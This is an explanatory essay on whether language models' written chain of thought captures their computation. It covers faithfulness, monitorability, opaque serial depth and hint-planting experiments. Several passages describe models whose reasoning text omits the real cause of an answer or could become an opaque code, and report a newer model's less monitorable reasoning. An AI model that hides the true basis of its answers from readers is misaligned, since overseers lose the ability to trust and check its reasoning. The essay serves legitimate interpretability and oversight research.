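# Does written chain-of-thought lose part of a model's reasoning, and can external scaffolding recover it?

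## How a language model reasons in text, and two ways the text can fall short

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes before its answer and reads back as it continues. For example, a model counting the days between two dates may write down the days left in the first month, then the whole months in between, then a running total, and finally the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that the practice began in 2022 as a prompting technique. People got better answers to simple logic and arithmetic problems when they showed a model worked examples or asked it to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write such steps unprompted, and they call these models reasoning models.

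The text helps the model reach answers it would otherwise miss, and people read it to try to understand where an answer came from. Researchers disagree about how much of the underlying computation the text conveys to a human reader or to the model itself, and about how much of the missing part external scaffolding can supply.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or word fragments. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026*, an introduction from the University of Edinburgh, uses the example of "unhappiness" to explain that a vocabulary containing every possible English word would be enormous, while a much smaller set of fragments can spell them all.

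Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) illustrates how this produces text with a film script in which a person talks to an AI assistant, but the assistant's reply has been torn off. A machine that can predict the next word of any text could restore the reply by predicting one word, adding it to the script, and repeating until the reply is complete. Chatbots generate text this way, whether it is a chain of thought or an answer.

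A forward pass is one run of the network, which ends in the choice of one token. The usual network is a transformer, which consists of a stack of layers. During a pass every token in the sequence has its own long list of numbers, a vector, and each layer revises that vector in turn. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A layer does two things. Its attention step brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and its feed-forward step works on the vector at one position. Both add their result to what was already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different symbols, as

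$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$. After the last layer the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities, from which the software draws the next token. All the vectors of numbers that the network computes during a pass are its activations, or hidden state.

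No position can attend to a later one, so adding a token doesn't change anything the network has computed for the older tokens. Software can therefore save the "keys" and "values" that attention uses to look up earlier positions, in what is called a KV cache. In the example from Sebastian Raschka's *KV cache*, the model processes the prompt "Time flies" and stores a key and a value for each token at every attention layer. After it picks "fast" as the next token, the next pass needs only "fast" and the cache. Without a cache, the model would repeat the same computations for every new token, as Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* explains. The cache saves time, and a computer could rebuild all of it from the text.

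Later passes can make only limited use of those stored activations. Suppose a 32-layer model computes a partial result in layer 20. Later positions can read it through attention, but only from layer 21 upwards, so twelve layers remain to build on it. To work on the result with all 32 layers again, the model has to write it down, because a written token enters the next pass at the bottom layer. The token channel is this route from a finished forward pass to later ones through the token it wrote. It is narrow because each pass computes thousands of numbers per layer but outputs a single entry from the vocabulary.

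### What faithfulness is, and what it is not

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with other good qualities of reasoning, and an invented example helps to separate them. A model receives a multiple-choice chemistry question, along with a remark that a professor favours answer C. The remark sways the model towards C, but the model writes a paragraph about oxidation states, never mentions the professor, and answers C.

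If C is right and every line about oxidation states holds, the paragraph is correct but unfaithful. Had the model written "the professor says C, so C", the text would have been faithful even if C were wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that similarly distinguishes describing how a model decided from supplying a sound argument for the task. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on the known right answers, since people need to understand a model's mistakes too.

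Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. The oxidation paragraph may fully convince a chemist. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend alongside a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the program worked. Persuasive text can also be wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a model that reported a security hole in a piece of code. It wrote that null characters inside a string would cause the program to reserve too little memory. Three language models serving as graders had the code and the reference answer, and all three accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

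Readability concerns only whether a person can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call this legibility. They score it separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A chain of thought in a language other than the user's gets zero for legibility but can still get full marks for coverage, and the reasoning in a perfectly legible one may be muddled throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded five reasoning models on hard problems they had solved, and the models averaged at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't establish faithfulness, because a model could in principle write out a complete derivation but reach its answer some other way. They used hard problems to make this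 less likely, because a model cannot solve a sufficiently difficult task without the written steps.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. It depends on the observer, whereas faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation. Li and colleagues ran a study much like the case of the professor, with hints from an authority attached to factual questions. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly distinguished the answers that had changed from those that had not. Seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the text remained unverified even though the monitor worked. The monitor may not even have needed the text, since a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Li and colleagues also found that a monitor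 can fail even when it has all the relevant information. On the security tasks, their jury matched the human labels for one model in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 53%.

Nobody can yet read a network's computation directly and compare it with the text, so researchers measure behaviour instead. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests monitorability and faithfulness separately. To test monitorability, the experimenters intervene to change the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence from the chain of thought alone. To test faithfulness, they give a second model the first model's answer and chain of thought on one question and have it predict the first model's answer to a similar question. The score reflects how much the chain of thought improves that prediction.

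This measure of faithfulness comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which reports that explanations helped the predictor for every model tested. So the text carries information about the model that wrote it. It is harder to tell from such a score how much the text leaves out, because a reader can often predict what a machine will do next without learning how it works.

### Loss to the reader and loss to the model

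People who call a chain of thought "lossy" may mean a loss to the reader or a loss to the model, and either can occur without the other. A loss to the reader occurs when part of the computation affected the answer but nobody can learn about it from the text, as with the professor's remark. A loss to the model occurs when later steps can no longer use a result that the model had computed, or must compute it again.

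Strings of dots are the clearest case of a loss to the reader alone. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that meaningless filler tokens could replace a readable chain of thought. A row of dots gives a human nothing to follow and scores zero for coverage on the scale of Emmons and colleagues, but the model can still use it to reach the answer.

The opposite case can occur in Hangman, where the host thinks of a secret word and shows where it contains the letters that the other player guesses. A reasoning model that plays host can pick the word in its chain of thought. However, standard chat interfaces discard the chain of thought at the end of each turn, so the model begins its next turn with only the public conversation, which doesn't include the word. The model has lost the word, even though an engineer with the full log could still read it.

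Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that greater skill cannot solve this problem. Whenever two different words both fit the public conversation, some question requires a different reply for each word. A model that has only the public conversation receives the same input whichever word it chose, so its replies follow the same probabilities and cannot be right for both words.

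To test real models, they let a game run for four turns and then split it into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed word. A run counted as consistent only if the model had kept the word out of the conversation and then said yes to that word and no other. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was consistent in 12% of 50 games. When the researchers left its earlier reasoning in the input, the rate was 98%. The network was the same in both conditions, so the loss came from the surrounding software, which had discarded that reasoning.

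Software can also prevent such losses. A scaffold is anything outside the network that stores, computes, checks or organises reasoning steps for it. The kinds in use are programs that do calculations, checkers that test a proof or a plan, controllers that split a job into many short model calls, notes and tables that the model rereads, and tools that translate activations into words for human readers.

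Researchers disagree about how much of today's performance comes from scaffolds. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that the best reasoning models work partly because ordinary software often guides and verifies their output. When asked whether OpenAI's 2026 solution of the unit distance problem in mathematics had needed such software, the company's Sébastien Bubeck pointed to the model's own chain of thought.

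### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

A text can serve the model well and still not show a reader how the model reasoned. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that this is because the text is state in the programming sense, the stored information from which a process continues. State has to contain what the next step needs, but it doesn't have to record how the previous step went.

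Their analogy is a room with a problem on a whiteboard. You may read the board and add one word, and every ten seconds you lose all memory of having been there. This goes on until the solution is on the board. You would probably write down intermediate results. You might do several sums in your head for each word you add, and use abbreviations that only you understand. Someone who watched the board from outside could easily misread it. The words on the board stand for tokens, and the ten seconds stand for the limited work that one forward pass can do. In symbols,

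$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". Each round adds one token to the sequence, and only the sequence passes to the next round.

The KV cache is only an apparent exception. It keeps activations after the pass that produced them, but the model could recompute them all from the tokens. Levy and colleagues' web version of *State over Tokens* accounts for this in an "advanced note", in which you reread the board from the beginning and redo the thinking behind every word before the clock starts in each round. The person in the room is therefore far from a complete amnesiac. In an unbroken run, nothing the model computed is gone for good. A result is lost to the model only in the sense that it sits too high in the stack of layers for later passes to do much with it. Hangman is different because the words themselves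 disappear from the board.

A simple function shows what reading such a board is like. The Catalan numbers turn up in many counting problems, for instance in how many ways one can arrange a given number of pairs of brackets. They begin with $C_0 = 1$ and continue by the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

Levy and colleagues imagine a function that receives the list so far, computes the next number and adds it to the list. After six calls, the list is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The last call computed 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42, so it used every earlier entry. But hardly anyone would accept "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" as an explanation of how the function arrived at 42, because it leaves out the multiplications and additions.

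The list also does not show which procedure produced it. Another rule gets each Catalan number by multiplying the previous one by a single factor: $C_n = C_{n-1}\cdot\frac{2(2n-1)}{n+1}$. For the last entry, this gives 14×3 = 42. A function that used this rule would leave exactly the same list, but it would ignore everything before the 14 when computing 42. Levy and colleagues add a version that computes two numbers per call and writes down only the second. Half of the results are never written down, and the function has to recompute them at the next call, so this version is a small example of both losses.

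So the text need not be complete, and it need not mean the same thing to the model as it does to us. Suppose the function adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it. The list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The function still returns 42 at the end, but a reader who reads the entries literally would get every one wrong. Levy and colleagues think words could behave the same way. When a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase may be a sign that the model is reconsidering, or it may act as a marker for something else.

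The example is much better evidence that the text is incomplete than that it carries private meanings. The text is incomplete because of how the network is built, since many layers of computation run before each token and one token cannot record all of it. The list with 10 added shows only that the update rule permits private meanings, not that a trained model uses them. Levy and colleagues note that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may tend to use words in their ordinary sense, because an elaborate code would go against its training or require extra computation. They leave open whether one text can be both an efficient state and a faithful record.

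They are less tentative about the existing evidence. One of their starting points is that reasoning tokens "are not a faithful explanation", and they treat earlier experiments as having established this. Their web version uses the softer "often unfaithful", which is easier to defend. Yoav Goldberg, one of the four authors, and Jacovi had argued in 2020 that such flat verdicts are unproductive, because any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to know how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

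How much the wording of the written steps matters is an empirical question, and specialists disagree sharply about it. Kambhampati compares the steps to mumbling that jogs the memory, where it barely matters what the words are. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, predictors did better when they could read the steps.

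## What theory says about how much tokens can carry

One bit can hold the answer to one yes-or-no question. A token chosen from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens carries at most $\log_2 V$ bits, which is about 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at sixteen bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, as much as roughly 3,950 of those tokens can carry. The ratio varies by model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) analyses a test model with a vocabulary of 151,936 and vectors of 2,048 numbers, which works out at no more than about 17.2 bits per token and, again at sixteen bits per number, 32,768 bits per vector.

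This arithmetic sets a minimum on how much a model must write. Suppose it tracks the order of sixteen books on a shelf through a series of swaps. The books can stand in $16! \approx 2.1 \times 10^{13}$ orders, so recording one order takes $\log_2 16! \approx 44.3$ bits. Two tokens can distinguish $10^{10}$ cases and three can distinguish $10^{15}$, so the model needs at least three. Three are enough only if the model uses a code that gives every possible order its own number. A reader could not follow that code, and the next pass would have to decode it. A plain list of the books takes at least sixteen tokens.

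Both capacities are upper limits. A token carries its full 16.6 bits only when all 100,000 vocabulary entries are equally likely, which never happens in ordinary prose. A token that had a 50% chance of coming next carries one bit.

The figure for the vector is less accurate. The network computes the vector from the text, so there cannot be more possible vectors than possible texts. There are at most $100{,}000^{1000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, so the vector at the end of one can carry at most about 16,600 bits. Later layers also cannot use every stored digit. They multiply and add the vector's entries, with rounding along the way, and a change in the last binary digit of one entry will hardly ever change the output token. So the ratio of nearly 4,000 to one is a poor guide to how much reasoning a token leaves out.

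### Why the cache does not remove the bottleneck

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define a language model as a function from the text so far to the next token. The text is the function's only input, and the KV cache can be recomputed from it, so the cache adds no information. An unbroken run therefore seems unable to lose anything, which makes it odd to call the text a bottleneck.

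Writing a chain of thought helps even when the software always picks the highest-scoring token. In that case the question determines the whole chain, so the chain contains no information that was not already in the question.

Having information is different from having worked out what follows from it. The expression "17 × 23" determines 391, but a model that needs 391 for its next step has to multiply first, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to do such work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues picture the network as a grid, with layers stacked upwards and tokens running to the right. Inside the network, results can move up to the next layer or right to a later token, but never down, so a result from an upper layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in.

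Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, and each step needs the previous result and uses one layer. A 32-layer model can do 32 steps in one pass. If it writes the result down, the next pass starts at step 33, and the fourth pass finishes the calculation. Without writing anything useful, the model never gets past step 32, however many cached positions it attends to, because every path through the grid passes through at most 32 layers.

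That assumes the intermediate result fits into one token. If the result is the order of the sixteen books and it appears only at the top layer, the pass can write just one token of it. The next pass cannot read the rest from the cache, because there is no higher layer to read it, so it has to repeat the calculation to write the second token. This is the mild form of loss to the model. The result is recoverable, but the model needs at least three passes to write out one state, and sixteen if it writes a plain list.

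Information can be lost for good when the text is deleted, summarized or handed to a different model. In the Hangman experiments, the software deleted the reasoning, and recomputing could not recover the secret word. A summary likewise loses whatever it omits. If it leaves out the order of the books, up to 44.3 bits are lost, and even a better model could only guess the order. A different model given the full text has all the words, but its weights differ, so it computes other activations from them. It gets the first model's unwritten results only if it can work them out itself.

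The cache also makes the restriction harder to define in bits than in depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, consider a rule that limits how many bits a model may output at a time. They point out that one pass could compute thousands of bits and store them in the cache, and thousands of later passes could do nothing except read them out. Such a system might behave just like one with no limit on its output. They add that it would be unreasonable to penalise every model that uses a cache, so the rule would need further clauses.

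### What written steps add to a fixed number of layers

Theorists study depth with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if their size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The circuits may also use gates that take a majority vote of many inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

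*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, using chain of thought, can imitate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens, one per gate. At each step, the vector for the current position specifies what kind of gate comes next and which two earlier values feed it. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward step computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a token that later steps can read from the bottom layer.

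Their example circuit has two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 negates input 1, and gate 4 takes the AND of input 2 and gate 3. When input 1 is 0 and input 2 is 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4, which is the answer.

The theorem holds for low-precision numbers and for vectors whose length grows only logarithmically with input length, but it allows a different network for each input length. It proves that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training would find them.

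How much the model gains depends on how much it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal bound the gain from both sides:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

Here $n$ is the input length, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with about $t(n)$ written steps. The left side means that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, by writing one token per machine step. The right side means that any problem a transformer can solve in $t(n)$ written steps can also be solved by a Turing machine with about $t(n)$ memory.

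| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that need logarithmic memory |
| About $n$ | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| About $n^2$ | Whether one point in a directed graph leads to another |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time |

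The bottom row is an equality, the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. The positive results assume an idealised transformer in which attention splits evenly among the positions it selects, a position cannot attend to itself, and vectors are normalised in a slightly more general way than usual. They also allow numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* adds that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

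The second row is surprising because a short chain of thought seems to help very little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where logarithmically many steps would help. Li, Liu and colleagues explain why in their own setting. If the model writes only $\log_2 n$ binary tokens, there are just $n$ possible chains. A shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one, so writing the tokens gives the model no extra power.

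Some of these separations rest on conjectures. For example, transformers without chain of thought cannot track five objects through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Complexity theorists believe it is but have not proved it.

Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Models that wrote out partial results and read them back learned it. To test whether written steps help only by showing the model more correct intermediate results during training, the researchers also trained a control model to predict the same partial results without being able to read them back. Its accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing one of five objects. The benefit therefore came from feeding results back in, as the depth argument predicts.

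None of this implies that a person could follow the text. The chain of thought in the two-gate example is "1, 1", which, like the list of Catalan numbers, does not show which operations produced it.

### How short can the text be?

The theorems so far describe what a long enough text makes possible. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how much text a problem requires. Their main example is parity, or whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A model can solve it by going through the string and writing "odd" or "even" after each digit, which takes about $N$ tokens for a string of length $N$. They prove that no chain of thought can solve parity with substantially fewer tokens.

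The proof applies to transformers in which each attention head looks at exactly one position, the one with the highest score. Which position that is can depend on the whole input, so a head can sometimes settle a question about every digit while looking at only one. For example, one head can check whether a string is all 1s by looking for a 0, with no written steps. The result therefore doesn't follow just from the fact that every digit matters and each head looks at only one.

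Amiri and colleagues therefore use a different argument. They show that if the chain of thought grows more slowly than the input, one can set a tenth of the digits so that they draw the attention of every head, and the answer then no longer depends on the other nine-tenths. Flipping any single digit changes the parity, so a chain of thought that short cannot compute it.

They obtain similar bounds for three more problems:

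- For the middle digit when multiplying two $N$-digit binary numbers, the chain must grow at least in proportion to $N$. The best construction they have uses about $N \log N$ tokens for the whole product.
- For the median of $N$ numbers it must again grow with $N$, and listing the lower half in order achieves this.
- For deciding whether one point in a graph leads to another, it must grow with $|E| \log |V|$, where $|E|$ is the number of connections and $|V|$ the number of points. Writing out a systematic search achieves this.

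Parity shows that token capacity alone does not determine how long the text must be. The running state is a single bit, and a token could hold sixteen, but the text still has to be as long as the input because the computation takes that many dependent steps.

The bounds cover the worst case and one idealised kind of attention, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another kind would allow much shorter chains that a model could still learn. Their experiments are consistent with the bounds. They trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 500 digits and kept only every $k$-th written step. Training succeeded up to about $k = 3$ and failed beyond that. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the input's length.

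Dots can't replace readable reasoning here, because a chain made only of filler tokens would have to grow faster than any power of the input length to compute parity in this model of attention. This is compatible with the earlier finding that dots can sometimes replace readable reasoning. Extra dots give the network more positions to compute at simultaneously, which helps with problems that split into parallel parts, but they don't return any result to the bottom layer.

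A network may also fail to learn a function that it can express. Parity is in TC⁰, and some theoretical transformers can compute it without writing any intermediate steps, but in practice models fail to learn it on long inputs unless their training includes those steps.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, explain why for a simplified network with one attention layer. A model that writes every step only has to learn that a value depends on two others, while one that skips a step has to learn a joint dependence on four. The amount of training data required grows roughly as $m^{2(r-1)}$, where $m$ is the length of the context and $r$ is the number of values that matter jointly. Doubling the context length therefore multiplies the data required by about 4 for a model that writes every step and by about 64 for one that skips a step. Skipping steps may therefore prevent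 a model from learning a task that its architecture could in principle perform.

### Several search paths in one vector

If a token carries so little information, a model could skip it and feed its final vector back into its bottom layer. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere built a system that does this, called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning by Superposition* that this can save many steps when the task is to find which of two places is reachable from a starting point on a map of one-way streets.

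Suppose streets lead from A to B, from A to C, and from C to D. A model that writes its steps has to name B or C first, and if B is a dead end it must go back. In the construction of Zhu and colleagues, a continuous thought contains all the places reached so far at once, as a sum of their vectors:

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

$V_c$ is the set of places within $c$ streets of the start, and $u_v$ is the vector for place $v$. The first thought is the sum of A, B and C, and the second also includes D.

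Two layers are enough to get from one thought to the next. The first layer stores with each street where it begins and ends. In the second, the current thought attends to every street that begins at a place already in the sum, and adds the place where that street ends. A feed-forward step then removes faint traces of other places and gives the remaining places equal weight. At the end, the network compares the two candidate destinations with the sum and picks the one that is in it.

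The number of thoughts needed is $D$, the greatest number of streets between any two connected places. The best result Zhu and colleagues cite for written reasoning takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ places. They note that nobody has proved a matching lower bound, so the theorem shows a faster method but does not prove that written reasoning must take more steps.

The known gap is also smaller on sparse maps. With 1,000 places and 2,000 streets, $n^2$ is a million, whereas the written search of Amiri and colleagues would take on the order of 20,000 tokens. (Their idealised model differs in its details, so this is only a rough comparison.)

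The construction also shows how much space a vector needs to keep its information usable. It gives every vocabulary entry a direction at right angles to all the others, then triples the number of dimensions to make room for working copies. Each place therefore takes three numbers, or 48 bits at sixteen bits per number, to record a single yes or no. Directions that are only nearly at right angles would need less space but would cause some interference.

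To see whether training finds such a solution, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on puzzles three or four streets deep. It solved almost all of them with continuous thoughts, but only about 75% with written steps, the same as with no steps. A twelve-layer network with written steps solved 83%, and guessing would give 50%. The two-layer network's attention went mainly to streets that began at places it could already reach, and its continuous thoughts resembled the vectors of those places. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training produces this behaviour on the same task.

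But the comparison puts written reasoning at a disadvantage. The training examples listed only the correct path, so the model had to name the right turn without searching first. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to write out a full search on graphs of 5 to 35 points, accuracy was perfect at every size. The text could hold the search, but it had to be longer.

Xu and Sato (2025) generalize this in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. The number of written steps has to grow with the size of a computation, while the number of continuous steps has to grow only with its depth. For example, adding sixteen numbers in pairs takes fifteen additions, so a model that writes one result per step needs fifteen steps. But the additions form only four levels, and a wide enough vector could hold all the results of one level, so four continuous steps suffice. However,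 the network itself has to grow with the size of the computation.

Xu and Sato also find a task on which written tokens do better than the continuous process they analyse. Some counting problems are too hard to solve exactly, but random samples can give a good estimate. Drawing tokens at random gives a model the randomness this requires, which the continuous process lacks because it is deterministic.

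### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "opaque serial depth" for how much sequential work a model can do without writing any of it down. They describe the model as a circuit whose gates each perform one simple operation, such as adding two numbers. They mark some points in the circuit as interpretable, which for an ordinary chatbot are the tokens it reads and writes. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no interpretable point along the way.

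Many circuits compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the limit on size, an astronomically large table of precomputed answers would make every model look shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit in practice, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the depth.

Sums account for much of the depth. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because two pairs can go first, and adding $T$ numbers takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds. A longer text therefore adds very little. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of

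$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

operations for a text of $T$ tokens, which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text adds 20. The version of Gemma 3 with one billion parameters has a bound of 4,490.

Changes to the architecture matter far more. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the vectors, $T$ the total number of tokens, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps.

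| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its steps | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer with continuous thoughts | $L \, T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Activations stored in a memory between queries | No bound in these terms |

Sheffield and colleagues have since proposed a stricter definition of what counts as interpretable. The model must have started out by learning to produce human-understandable material at that point, its set of possible outputs must not have grown since, and developers must not have trained it to treat the tokens as another kind of data. They also allow more powerful gates, and for a standard transformer they arrive at roughly

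$$L \left(4 \lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $S$ that of the text. A model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 2,624. With 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row, the same model would reach about 2.6 million.

The absolute figures depend on which operations a single gate can perform, so only figures from the same method are comparable. For the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the newer method gives about 1,900 for the layers, less than half the earlier bound for the whole model. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by the newer method.

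Under this definition, scaffolds that work in text add no opaque depth. Even if a model summarises its context, keeps written notes or exchanges messages with other models, the longest unwritten path is still one forward pass. A looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before it writes a token, multiplies the depth by the number of loops. If the loops also share one KV cache, early loops at the next token can use results from late loops at the current one. Information can then move down the layers without being written out, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

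The chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much less monitorable than those of the company's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but regard greater computational depth as one possible cause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that the models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

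A low depth limits how long a chain of dependent steps can stay out of the text. It does not limit how much the model does in parallel within a pass, and thousands of sequential operations are still a nontrivial amount. A low depth also doesn't guarantee that the text is readable. Sheffield and colleagues classify a chain of thought as interpretable even if training has garbled it, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before they train the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, citing *State over Tokens*, that an interpretable point is a snapshot of the computation and far from an explanation of it.

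### Does the gap close as the text grows?

Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, make a claim that seems to undercut much of this. They want to explain why models under training settle on a certain length of reasoning, and for that purpose they treat reasoning as movement through a continuous space of meanings. Written steps can land only on certain points in that space. But the number of ways to phrase a thought grows exponentially with the number of tokens, so the points become dense, and Gan and colleagues conclude that the expected difference between the ideal continuous step and the best written one shrinks to zero. With $K$ tokens, a space of $D$ dimensions and some constant $c > 1$, the bound on the error shrinks like

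$$c^{-K/D}$$

Gan and colleagues leave the $D$ in the exponent abstract, but suppose it is 4,096, the length of a typical vector. In the best case, where each of 100,000 possible tokens leads to a usefully different point, halving the error would take $4096 / 16.6 \approx 247$ tokens. Sixteen halvings would take about 3,950, the figure from the capacity arithmetic at the start. In that case, the theorem amounts to the claim that one can write out a vector digit by digit, given enough text.

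The premise is also too weak to support the conclusion. Gan and colleagues assume that exponentially many token sequences have the same meaning. But a thousand paraphrases of "add the two totals" all lie at or near one point, so they don't fill the space between that thought and a different one. A dense covering requires the further assumption that new phrasings spread out through the space. Finally, the theorem concerns the best written step that exists, and does not show that a model can find that step within the layers of its forward passes.

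Given polynomially many steps, a model that reasons in written tokens can solve every problem in P, so using vectors instead wouldn't let it solve more of them. The choice between tokens and vectors still affects how many steps the model needs, as in the sum of sixteen numbers.

A text long enough to reproduce a vector exactly might be useless to a reader. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a system that translates its final activations into large blocks of text, translates them back at the next step, and is trained only on whether its answers are correct. If the translation is nearly perfect, the system works as if it had passed the activations along directly, and the words may become an arbitrary code. They count this system as opaque even though every step is written in English.

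## Experiments that edit the question or the written reasoning

In theory, a model's reliance on its written reasoning need not depend on whether people can read it. Experimenters can test whether trained models rely on this text without looking inside the network, by changing something the model reads and seeing whether its answer changes. Some add a hint to the question. Others cut, corrupt or reword the reasoning, or have the model continue many times from a chosen sentence.

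*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model.

### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual procedure. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to another option. For example, the hint may be that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

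$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The advantage of this design is that the experimenter knows one real cause of the answer because they planted it. The rate covers only that cause.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts, they attributed answers to authority figures, or labelled the answers in the prompt's worked examples to form a positional pattern. These features swayed the models' answers on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, but the chains of thought did not mention the features.

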